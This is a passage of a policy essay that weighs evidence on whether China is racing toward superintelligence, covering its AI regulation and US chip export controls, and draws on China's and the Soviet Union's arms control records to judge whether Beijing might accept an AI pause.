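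The criteria used to judge local officials are better evidence, because officials' careers depend on them. Graylin and colleagues report that China assesses regional leaders on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. These criteria give an official good reason to help a robot factory open in his city, and much less reason to support a costly training run that may produce nothing for years. Health companies face similar pressure, because their products increasingly have to save the public insurance system money before anyone will pay for them. This is moderate evidence that most of the Chinese state favors adopting AI, although a small, secret national project could still exist.

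The companies building frontier models are more ambitious. DeepSeek is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires them, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has spoken of superintelligence. But Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally use "AGI" to mean a system "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company can pursue AGI in that sense simply to sell labour-saving software. These statements are therefore weak evidence that the companies are racing, and almost no evidence that the state is.

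Open release is stronger evidence against the claim that China is racing. A government that expected superintelligence to bring decisive power would be foolish to let American rivals download its best models. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that Xi's commitment to openness implies he rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Text models earn little in China, so the laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers, and free models are good advertising. The laboratories' leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. But that same July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after officials had talked to technology companies about limiting foreign access. Graylin thinks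 the laboratories may not have known, officials may have disagreed, or the planned restriction may have been narrow. Allowing open release while preparing the power to end it looks more like hedging than racing.

### The dispute over whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, denies that China is in a race with the United States for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than their audience does and profit from policies that treat AI as a contest. They also see little of the secrecy and strict technology control that surrounded nuclear weapons.

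American companies would have the same reason to warn of a Chinese race whether or not there was one, so their motives can't show whether the warning is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger when it rests on China's conduct. Open release, local incentives and the unbought H200 chips are all evidence against an all-out race.

Serious evidence also points the other way. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He concludes that catching up in capability remained a top priority for China's leaders even as they worried more about safety. Chinese labs have since stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's chips, which takes sustained effort. The reported plans to restrict model exports would also weaken the argument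 from openness if Beijing carried them out.

But a government can want to catch up without wanting to reach superintelligence first, and much of the evidence that China is racing shows only that it wants to catch up. China's conduct fits adoption and hedging better than an all-out national race, though some of its companies would clearly like to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start to race if Americans convince it that a race is under way.

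An analyst in Beijing who applied the same tests to the United States would find more evidence of racing than in China. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, their best models are mostly secret, and the president says that whoever wins AI wins. But she would also find that the United States has offered China 750,000 powerful chips, which a country determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to do. And in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products around the world, as a country interested in adoption would. She might reasonably conclude that American companies are racing, and that their government wants both to win the race and to sell American AI abroad.

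### What domestic regulation proves

Chinese models have to pass government reviews of safety and content before release, though Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover later changes. Whether such rules are a sign that Beijing would accept limits on AI, as advocates of a pause sometimes suggest, depends on what the rules limit. Political control concerns who owns a company, what its models may say and whether its founder shows respect for the party. A capability limit would stop even an obedient company from training a model above a certain level.

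Nearly all the known cases are examples of political control. The government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, then blocked the deal on national security grounds. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, vanished from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. Wang, who describes both cases, argues that Chinese founders have learned from them to defer to the government. Neither case stopped anyone from training a better model. Blocking the Manus sale kept a valuable company under Chinese ownership, which is weak evidence that China is racing or hedging rather than focusing on adoption.

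The delay over the H200 chips came closer to limiting capability, because it left Chinese laboratories with less compute than they might have had. But Beijing's apparent motives were security and self-reliance, so the delay isn't evidence that Beijing wanted less powerful AI.

Some of China's safety policy concerns larger dangers. In July 2024 a major party document called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan notes that the clause appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the party's concerns about AI-generated content were in a separate section. But two years later, people close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo, writing in the same report, was more hopeful. He thought Xi's remarks in Shanghai about AI safety were groundbreaking, and he described a growing network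 of Chinese institutions that test advanced models. But he saw little public evidence that even the most capable of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could legally demand to examine a company's model before release.

A government racing to develop AI would also have reasons to censor chatbots and control founders, so these rules give little reason to prefer any of the three accounts. They do show that Beijing can make its companies obey, often quickly and with little public argument. If China agreed to a pause, it might find it easier than Washington to enforce one at home, but it may not want to pause even if it can.

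### Slow progress under export controls

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, American chip controls would explain the lag as well as restraint would, particularly after the rule of 16 November 2026. Someone who thinks Beijing is cautious might still call it restraint.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, issued the new rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know is providing Chinese companies with compute above a set threshold. The threshold is roughly the compute of 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks. Each company approved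 in May could have bought about a hundred times that much compute in H200s.

An exporter must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and if the operator refuses to say, that normally counts against the sale. Other provisions require licences for chips going to five countries that the US government regards as smuggling risks, and make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules had already banned much of this renting, which surprised many of the companies involved.

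BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury, which leads America's AI talks with China, therefore helped to write the newest US restriction on Chinese AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

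If the rule works as Moolenaar hopes, China will slow down whether its leaders want to race or to focus on adoption, so a slowdown should hardly change observers' minds about which they want. The controls also make it harder for Beijing to demonstrate restraint, because outsiders can't tell a laboratory that has chosen not to train a larger model from one that couldn't get the chips.

Continued fast progress under tighter controls would be a little more informative, since it would take more determination. But it might also mean only that the controls are being evaded. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt China, but that its companies have learned to work around them, so further tightening will achieve less.

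How laboratories use scarce chips would be better evidence, because a chip being used for training can't serve customers. If a racing laboratory lost its rented compute, it would turn away paying users to protect its next training run, while a laboratory interested in adoption would delay the run to keep its customers. Analysts could look for signs of this in prices, waiting lists and release dates, although a company's choice would only be indirect evidence of what the government wanted.

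Chinese developers told Graylin that laboratories short of compute are more likely to neglect safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since thorough testing also uses chips. Controls meant to keep China from getting dangerous AI might therefore make the AI China does build less safe.

### Acts that would separate the accounts

Beijing could provide much better evidence than any of this. It could require companies to get a licence before any training run above a certain size, whatever the model was for. A racing government might also pass such a law, but approve every application or use it to direct chips to a favourite laboratory. If Beijing refused a leading Chinese company a licence because the model might be too dangerous, that would be strong evidence against racing. It would show for the first time that Beijing was willing to limit capability as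 well as political independence.

China could also declare the location, power supply and number of chips of each of its large data centres. A racing government would be very reluctant to do this, because an enemy could use the list to judge its strength and choose targets. A hedging government might agree, since it could still race later in the declared buildings. A declaration would therefore be strong evidence against racing but would not help much in distinguishing adoption from hedging.

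Seeing how Beijing responds when staying near the frontier becomes very expensive would help separate those two possibilities. If American companies began training runs that cost ten times as much as today's, a government interested in adoption could let DeepSeek fall two years behind and keep spreading cheaper models, but a government that was hedging would pay to keep at least one laboratory close to the frontier.

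Other acts would suggest that China is racing. Beijing could pool the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese companies in a single secret project, ban the publication of China's best models, or suddenly buy every H200 on offer despite the conditions. None of these would be conclusive alone, since Beijing might ban publication because it fears misuse, or rush to buy chips because it fears the next American rule. If several happened within a few months, it would be hard to keep believing that China was mainly interested in adoption.

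## China's record on arms control

For sixty years, other governments have asked China to limit its nuclear weapons, and Americans have long said about those requests what Bessent says about AI. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, collects examples. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official early in Trump's first term, thought the Chinese were "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risks. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under Obama, saw no Chinese interest in formal talks about limits. But China has also signed treaties after denouncing them for years, including one that committed it to stop testing nuclear weapons. This record gives some idea of when China agrees to limits it previously refused.

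### From refusal to signature

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China had not yet built a bomb. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the three powers had tried to bring China into the treaty to keep it from building one. The Chinese government replied on 31 July by calling for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a world summit to discuss it, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. After exploding its first bomb on 16 October 1964, it described the Moscow treaty in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) as "a big fraud" meant to protect the three powers' monopoly.

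In June 1966 China turned down an American overture. The American ambassador had asked whether it would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the Moscow treaty. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, answered that China would not join the treaty "under any circumstance" or attend any disarmament conference, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

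China never signed the 1963 treaty, but it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, and in 1996 it signed a treaty that also banned underground tests. The 1966 statement was therefore a reliable guide to whether China would sign the 1963 treaty, but not to its later position on test bans in general.

China accepted four main limits over those decades.

| Step | What China gave up | What it already had | Pressure or benefit |
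|---|---|---|---|
| Last test in the open air, October 1980; promise to hold no more, March 1986 | Atmospheric tests | A hydrogen bomb and the ability to test underground | The other nuclear powers had already moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1992 | Helping other countries get nuclear weapons | Its own weapons, which the treaty let it keep | Isolation after 1989; France was joining too |
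| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, September 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 45 tests | A Japanese aid freeze and protests from neighbours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signed January 1993, ratified April 1997 | Chemical weapons, and some secrecy about its chemical industry | A nuclear deterrent | Trade limits on non-members; Japan's duty to remove old weapons |

China gave up little by ending atmospheric nuclear tests and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had already held 23 tests in the atmosphere when it stopped, based on Nuclear Weapon Archive's count of 45 Chinese tests, 22 of them underground. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers because it had exploded a bomb before 1967. Joining did restrict the help China could give friendly countries. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) reports that China had given direct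 and extensive help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s.

Sha Zukang, a leading Chinese arms negotiator in the 1990s, explained the change in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He said China saw no reason to join the treaty at first, because other countries had written it before China entered the United Nations and most Western governments had no diplomatic relations with China. Deng Xiaoping's opening to the world gave China a reason to join. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, add that Beijing was trying to repair its image after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

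Sha also describes how China nearly opposed an indefinite extension of the treaty in 1995, when members had to choose between that and a fixed period. He had worked with the Americans for an indefinite extension for almost three years, but on the eve of the conference he learned that his government had decided to back 25 years at most. He says he got the decision reversed by arguing that many poor countries friendly to China were sponsoring the indefinite extension, that a 25-year term would give other countries a date by which to prepare their own bombs, and that Chinese opposition would achieve nothing because the sponsors already had the majority they needed.

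Sha was recalling his own success 21 years later, and he dated China's accession to the treaty to 1993 instead of 1992. But EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) confirms that China supported the indefinite extension. If Sha's account is right, a foreign government that had learned China's settled position that week would have made the wrong forecast.

### The last tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the closest thing in China's record to an AI pause, because it restricts the development of weapons as well as their use. Without tests, a country finds it hard to design new warheads it can trust. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China capped its own weapons under verifiable conditions.

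China promised on 5 October 1993 to help conclude the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by the end of 1996, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford summary of a report on China's part in the talks. It tested a bomb the same day. Negotiations opened in January 1994, and their chairman hoped to finish by the spring of 1995. Acronym Institute (1996) reports that France and China prevented this, and that China did so because it wanted to keep testing. China had a practical reason to test because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, its older warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile missile that later became the backbone of its nuclear force.

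Meanwhile, pressure on China to stop testing grew. Japan suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site, formally protested. Once France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts suspected China had called off a test the previous autumn because of the pressure. After China signed the test ban treaty, Japan opened talks on about $5.3 billion in loans and later restored the grants.

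In June 1996, Chinese negotiators dropped their demand that the nuclear test ban treaty exempt "peaceful" explosions, The Independent reported. They also agreed to stop testing when the treaty was ready to sign, instead of waiting for it to take effect. China held one more small test on 29 July, which The Independent suggested may have been meant to calibrate instruments for computer simulations. China began a moratorium the next day and said it already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. China signed the treaty directly after the United States on 24 September, the day it opened for signature, according to China's Foreign Ministry.

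China had fought hardest over inspections. The Irish Times' *All nuclear testing ends in theory with Chinese blast* reported at the time that China worried Western governments would use them to gather intelligence. China also objected to inspections based on evidence from countries' own satellites and sensors, because few countries had any. Its objection to foreign inspectors was real, but it was willing to negotiate. According to Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian institute, China wanted an inspection to need two-thirds of the votes on the treaty's 51-member council. That would have been 34 votes, and China accepted 30.

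The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty left China far behind the United States. Wu counts 1,050 American tests to 45 Chinese, and says that stopping there held China's programme at a low technical level. CISAC's *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* also concludes that a ban would restrict China more than the other nuclear powers. In 2002 a Chinese weapons scientist was still complaining that the superpowers had wanted to lock in their advantage. Zhang Xuanming of Alibaba makes the same complaint about an AI pause, but China's leaders signed the test ban despite the disadvantage.

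Chemical weapons were easier to give up, since China had a nuclear deterrent and the convention already had many members. China declared some old production sites, although American officials have questioned whether the list was complete. Membership opened China's chemical industry to routine international inspection and obliged Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China. In the first week of September 2026, the head of the treaty's inspectorate toured sites where this work is under way, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). Because those weapons are Japanese, the visit is little evidence of how China would receive inspectors looking for Chinese violations.

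### Learning or adaptation

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked in *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) whether China's leaders had changed their beliefs about security or only their behaviour. A government adapts when it responds to new rewards and penalties without changing those beliefs. It learns when the beliefs change, for example when it decides that it can feel safer when a rival does too. Johnston found more adaptation than learning. The difference would matter for an AI pause, because a government that had only adapted would have a reason to abandon the pause once the rewards ran out.

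Two of Sha's three arguments are adaptation. Siding with friendly poor countries protected China's reputation, and not opposing a majority that had already won avoided a pointless quarrel. The third, his warning that other countries would prepare their own bombs, is closer to learning, because he treats a rule that China once despised as protection for China.

Medeiros gives American policy more of the credit. In his thesis on China's exports of nuclear and missile technology from 1980 to 2001, he argues that American rewards and penalties did much to curb them. The rewards included access to civilian nuclear technology and satellite launches, and the penalties included six rounds of sanctions. These measures worked best where Chinese officials accepted the rule in principle, had the staff to enforce it and were not pursuing a more important foreign policy goal. China greatly reduced its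 nuclear exports, but it was still helping the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran in 2002.

Medeiros later turned the research into a book, *Reluctant Restraint*. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, American diplomacy also helped China recognise that proliferation was dangerous. If so, penalties can eventually produce learning, and the two explanations are less opposed than they look. But Medeiros mostly describes limits on what China sold to others, and giving up an export contract is much easier than giving up a weapon or an AI model that the leadership thinks it needs.

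Wu's more recent work supports Johnston's view. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) describes a Chinese tradition of valuing secrecy and putting military build-up ahead of reassuring rivals. Wu wants China to stop seeing arms control as a tool for holding it back and to recognise a shared interest in preventing nuclear war. He still has to argue for this, so China probably did not learn it in the 1990s.

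### Refusals that have lasted

China has never ratified the test ban treaty. In 1999, Sha said that ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would help, according to The Independent. The US Senate had rejected the treaty two weeks earlier and has not approved it since. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, but the treaty cannot take effect without China and the United States, among others. Because the United States has not ratified it either, China's failure to do so is poor evidence of unusual bad faith. In China Daily (2014), Sha recalled the "great pressure" Washington put on China during the negotiations.

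China's refusal to discuss cuts in its nuclear arsenal is more telling. In the early 1980s, China said it would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. Gill and Medeiros report that by 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, and that it later seemed likely to add conditions about the quality of the weapons. The United States and Russia have since cut their arsenals by much more than half, but China still hasn't joined talks.

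In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to force China into three-way arms control talks with Russia. The Diplomat's *Can China Be Compelled Into Arms Control?* (2020) describes the administration's threats to leave other agreements, resume nuclear tests and outspend China. Wu says the campaign failed. A senior Chinese arms control official answered that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. That would have meant scrapping several thousand American warheads, which no president would do, so in practice the answer was a firm refusal. The American terms were also unbalanced, because equal cuts would have left China far behind.

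Since then China has been closing the gap by expanding its arsenal. Wu estimates that its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and says China is building 320 new missile silos. In the mid-1990s, Johnston judged in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* that China already had the technical capacity to double or triple its forces, but that whether it did so would depend on military doctrine, money, treaty commitments and American decisions. China could have expanded much earlier, so its small arsenal was partly a choice.

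In its November 2025 arms control white paper, the Chinese government still promises to keep its nuclear arsenal at the "minimum level", according to China Daily. The arsenal has more than doubled in ten years. Wu argues that Chinese planners think they need a larger arsenal because they fear American missile defences and weapons aimed at their launchers. University of Technology Sydney (2025) interprets the white paper as an effort to equalise deterrence with the United States more than to promote arms control.

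China has also suspended talks over other disputes with the United States. In July 2024 it suspended discussions with Washington on arms control and proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan, eight months after the discussions had resumed. Two decades earlier, Medeiros found that Chinese officials treated some of their pledges as political commitments that depended on good relations with Washington. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, military exchanges were the first thing Beijing cut. If China treated an AI pause the same way, a dispute over Taiwan might end it.

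### Has China kept its promises?

McGuire says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. The most serious recent charge is that it broke its nuclear testing moratorium. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Earlier American reports said that China had interrupted data from monitoring stations on its territory.

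Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, rejected American "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. A former American compliance official, writing in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, finds the charge highly credible, partly because experts have known for years that decoupling works. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, notes that outside experts found the event technically difficult to judge, but that Washington may have other intelligence. Trump had called for new American tests a few months before DiNanno spoke, so the accusation was useful to the administration. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing any intelligence Washington has.

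The rest of the record is mixed. China met its 1993 promise to finish the test ban by 1996, and it began its testing moratorium after one last test, as it had said it would. Its missile exports led to years of disputes with Washington over what it had promised. China seems to have been most reliable in keeping simple, public commitments with a set date.

### The missing Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire also argues that China is reluctant because its leaders have never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962. He says the two countries' nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before then, but within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and the Moscow test ban. In his account, the scare gave both governments a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe.

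The theory fits one part of the record well. The measures that followed the Cuban crisis were meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, and China has been especially reluctant to discuss measures like these. Its smaller arsenal doesn't fully explain the reluctance, because such measures wouldn't require it to give up any warheads.

China has been through nuclear crises. Wu lists American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during the border conflict of 1969. Sha says that no other country has lived for decades under a real danger of nuclear attack. Wu thinks China learned from these threats to build weapons before discussing limits. China had no bomb in the 1950s and only a small arsenal in 1969, whereas both superpowers could do terrible damage to each other during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A nuclear crisis may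 encourage restraint only if it leaves both sides frightened of what they themselves could do.

Governments also sign arms control agreements without a crisis. China accepted the nuclear test ban after Japan froze aid and after some awkward months as the last country still testing. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent, in 1959, before the Cuban missile crisis. A shared scare might well make China more willing to limit AI, but the test ban shows that diplomatic and economic pressure can sometimes be enough.

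### Limits on military AI

China has reversed one refusal about AI. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, it rejected an American proposal to limit the role of AI in launching nuclear weapons. In *China won't rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, published in The Hill, the commentator Gordon Chang wrote that China's refusal to discuss a ban suggested it would let AI control launches. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must make the decision to launch. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the agreement the most significant advance in the two countries' AI talks.

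Beijing reversed its May refusal after six months. There is no public account of what changed. Perhaps Beijing wanted to save the concession for a meeting between presidents. It gave up little, because the promise covers one decision that few leaders would want to hand to a machine, and it comes with no inspections. McGuire doubts that either country would give up AI in any other military role.

At international summits on responsible military AI, China has become less willing to sign as the texts have become more specific. It joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, it declined to endorse a more detailed blueprint that the United States supported. Neither country signed the final declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China has also not joined an American-led declaration on military AI that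 Camp and Bachman say 55 countries have endorsed.

In 2018, Chinese diplomats at UN talks in Geneva supported a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Their definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such weapons. The 2025 white paper says that military AI systems "must remain under human control at all times", according to Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The United States has resisted any binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

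All of these commitments concern how AI is used, so an army can keep them and still build the most capable AI it can. They are evidence that China will accept some rules about AI, but very little evidence about whether it would accept a pause. The test ban is still the better precedent for a pause.

### Does China have to catch up first?

The record suggests that China may accept a limit only after it has caught up. It refused a test ban in 1963, when it had no bomb, and accepted one in 1996, when it had a working deterrent. It refuses to cut its arsenal while the American and Russian ones are several times larger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* reports that China still gives this difference as its reason.

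However, the hypothesis fails on its most important case if catching up means becoming equal. In 1996 China had held about one test for every 23 American ones, and its warheads were less advanced. But it had enough to deter an attack, and perhaps enough test data to finish the warheads it most wanted. Its decision is better described as waiting until it had enough than as waiting until it was equal.

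The hypothesis that China signs once it has enough can never be wrong if "enough" means whatever China had when it signed. It is more useful if outsiders can tell in advance what would be enough. In the 1990s they had some evidence, because China had publicly named the year by which it wanted a treaty and was visibly working through a series of nuclear tests. No Chinese official has said publicly what level of AI would be enough.

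Whether China would agree to a pause may depend on what its leaders think AI is for. A country with a few dozen warheads that would survive an attack can deter a rival with thousands, so it can accept being behind in nuclear weapons. China's leaders may also accept being behind in AI if they mainly want it for everyday uses, and the AI they already have may be good enough for those. But if they fear an American system that could disable their nuclear forces, they have a reason to refuse a pause until China catches up with the United States. By then, both countries might have trained the systems that the pause was meant to prevent.

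McGuire and Wu disagree about how to change China's position. McGuire wants tighter export controls to stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because he expects a frightened China to bargain seriously. Wu thinks pressure confirms China's belief that arms control is a trap, and that Beijing will discuss risks once it trusts its own deterrent. The failed campaign of 2020 supports Wu. But since 2015 China's arsenal has more than doubled and its talks with Washington have gone backwards, so greater strength hasn't yet made it more willing to talk either.

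Pressure from several sources helped bring about China's 1996 moratorium on nuclear testing. Gill and Medeiros stress that the developing world wanted testing to stop, and China said when it announced the moratorium that it was responding to countries without nuclear weapons. The Star Tribune's *Three lessons for limiting China's nuclear arms* also credits other governments, along with direct appeals to China's senior leaders. An American president seeking an AI pause would now have less of this help, because many poorer countries are asking for more access to AI and China is offering it.

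The United States has also preferred limits that suit its position. It proposed nuclear test bans when it was ahead, and had held more than a thousand tests before it stopped. Even then, its Senate would not ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably predict that Washington, too, will agree to stop training larger models only once it has the ones it wants.

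If China follows precedent, its first sign of interest in a pause may look like a refusal. In 1993 it tested a nuclear bomb on the day it promised to help ban such tests, and it kept testing for almost three years. The AI equivalent would be an offer to stop at a stated future date while Chinese companies hurried to finish their largest training runs. Many in Washington would call that stalling, and they might be right, but China behaved the same way in the 1990s and then signed the test ban treaty.

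## How other reluctant states came to sign, or did not

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, turned down an American request for talks on limiting missile defences. In May 1972 his government signed a treaty that banned nearly all of them. The Soviet Union at first rejected an American proposal to scrap medium-range nuclear missiles, then accepted it. But it never accepted the first American plan to control atomic energy. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but India never has. Governments have released many of their secret papers on these decisions, so we can compare the reasons officials gave publicly for refusing with what they thought in private.

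### Kosygin at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. By 1967 the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and President Lyndon Johnson hoped to avoid building an American one. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought such systems would speed up the arms race. If one country could stop some of its enemy's missiles, the enemy would buy more, and missiles cost less than defences.

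Kosygin said he found this argument repellent. In London in February 1967, he told British ministers that his government had not made a final decision on missile defence, then asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, has the British record.

Kosygin met Johnson that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* is a later summary of their exchanges. On 23 June Kosygin said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered offensive weapons as well as defensive ones. McNamara replied that he had meant both, and Johnson repeated this that afternoon.

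Two days later Kosygin raised the same objection. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson corrected him again and asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet negotiators. Kosygin answered that discussing military budgets could only be academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. He offered to bring experts from Moscow if Johnson really wanted disarmament, but saw little hope of it until Vietnam and the Middle East were settled.

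None of his reasons was a good guide to what his government would sign. Johnson had already agreed to discuss offensive weapons. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty while the Vietnam War was still going on, and the treaty left most people in both countries undefended.

The Soviet government probably hadn't made up its mind when Kosygin refused, though an American observer could reasonably have thought the refusal was firm, since he kept to it after getting the concession he had asked for. An American diplomat in Moscow wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 4 August about a talk with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin indicated that his government had debated the question at length, and complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments no diplomat could answer. The diplomat took him to mean the military. According to the letter, also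 in the National Security Archive, Dobrynin thought McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin privately rather than in front of a large lunch party.

When an undecided government refuses, its refusal may sound like a firm position or a bargaining position, though it is neither. China's leaders may also be undecided, since Rendall and colleagues' judgement suggests they haven't yet settled on a race to superintelligence.

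### The road to the ABM Treaty

Moscow agreed to talks in the summer of 1968. An American commentary from that year, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), called this a "sudden agreement" and credited McNamara. It also warned that neither country was about to give up its defences. Washington still planned a $5 billion system against Chinese missiles, and the Russians did not intend to tear down their unfinished one. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969.

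By then the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. *The New Balance in Asia* argues that Moscow became more interested in talks because it was aware of this parity. A country with far fewer missiles than its rival may fear that a limit would lock in its disadvantage, but once it has drawn level, it may see the limit as protecting its gains. The Soviets had also come to place less value on the missile defences they were being asked to give up. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognised that a determined attack would overwhelm the system.

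*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), which includes the CIA memorandum, also shows how reluctant the American side was. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that banning ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make it easier for the Soviets to retaliate after an American first strike. Nixon wanted 12 American ABM sites and something to bargain with, but the programme survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie.

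In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each country defend only its capital from missiles. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get Congress to fund more sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and in August it strongly reaffirmed its position. American officials worried that if the Soviet answer leaked, Congress would lose what enthusiasm it had for funding the American system. Besides revealing some awkward things about American intentions, the offer revealed much more about Soviet intentions than two days of talks at Glassboro had.

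The 1972 treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. Burr also records that the Soviets proposed an explicit ban on nationwide defences. The treaty came with an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which the Department of State (1972) described as limited in scope and time. Kosygin's government therefore got limits on both kinds of weapon, which he had asked for in 1967.

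Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other with their own satellites, without inspectors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't permit one, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it was a violation. The treaty survived that dispute, but the United States withdrew in 2002 to build the kind of missile defences it had once asked Moscow to give up.

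### The zero option

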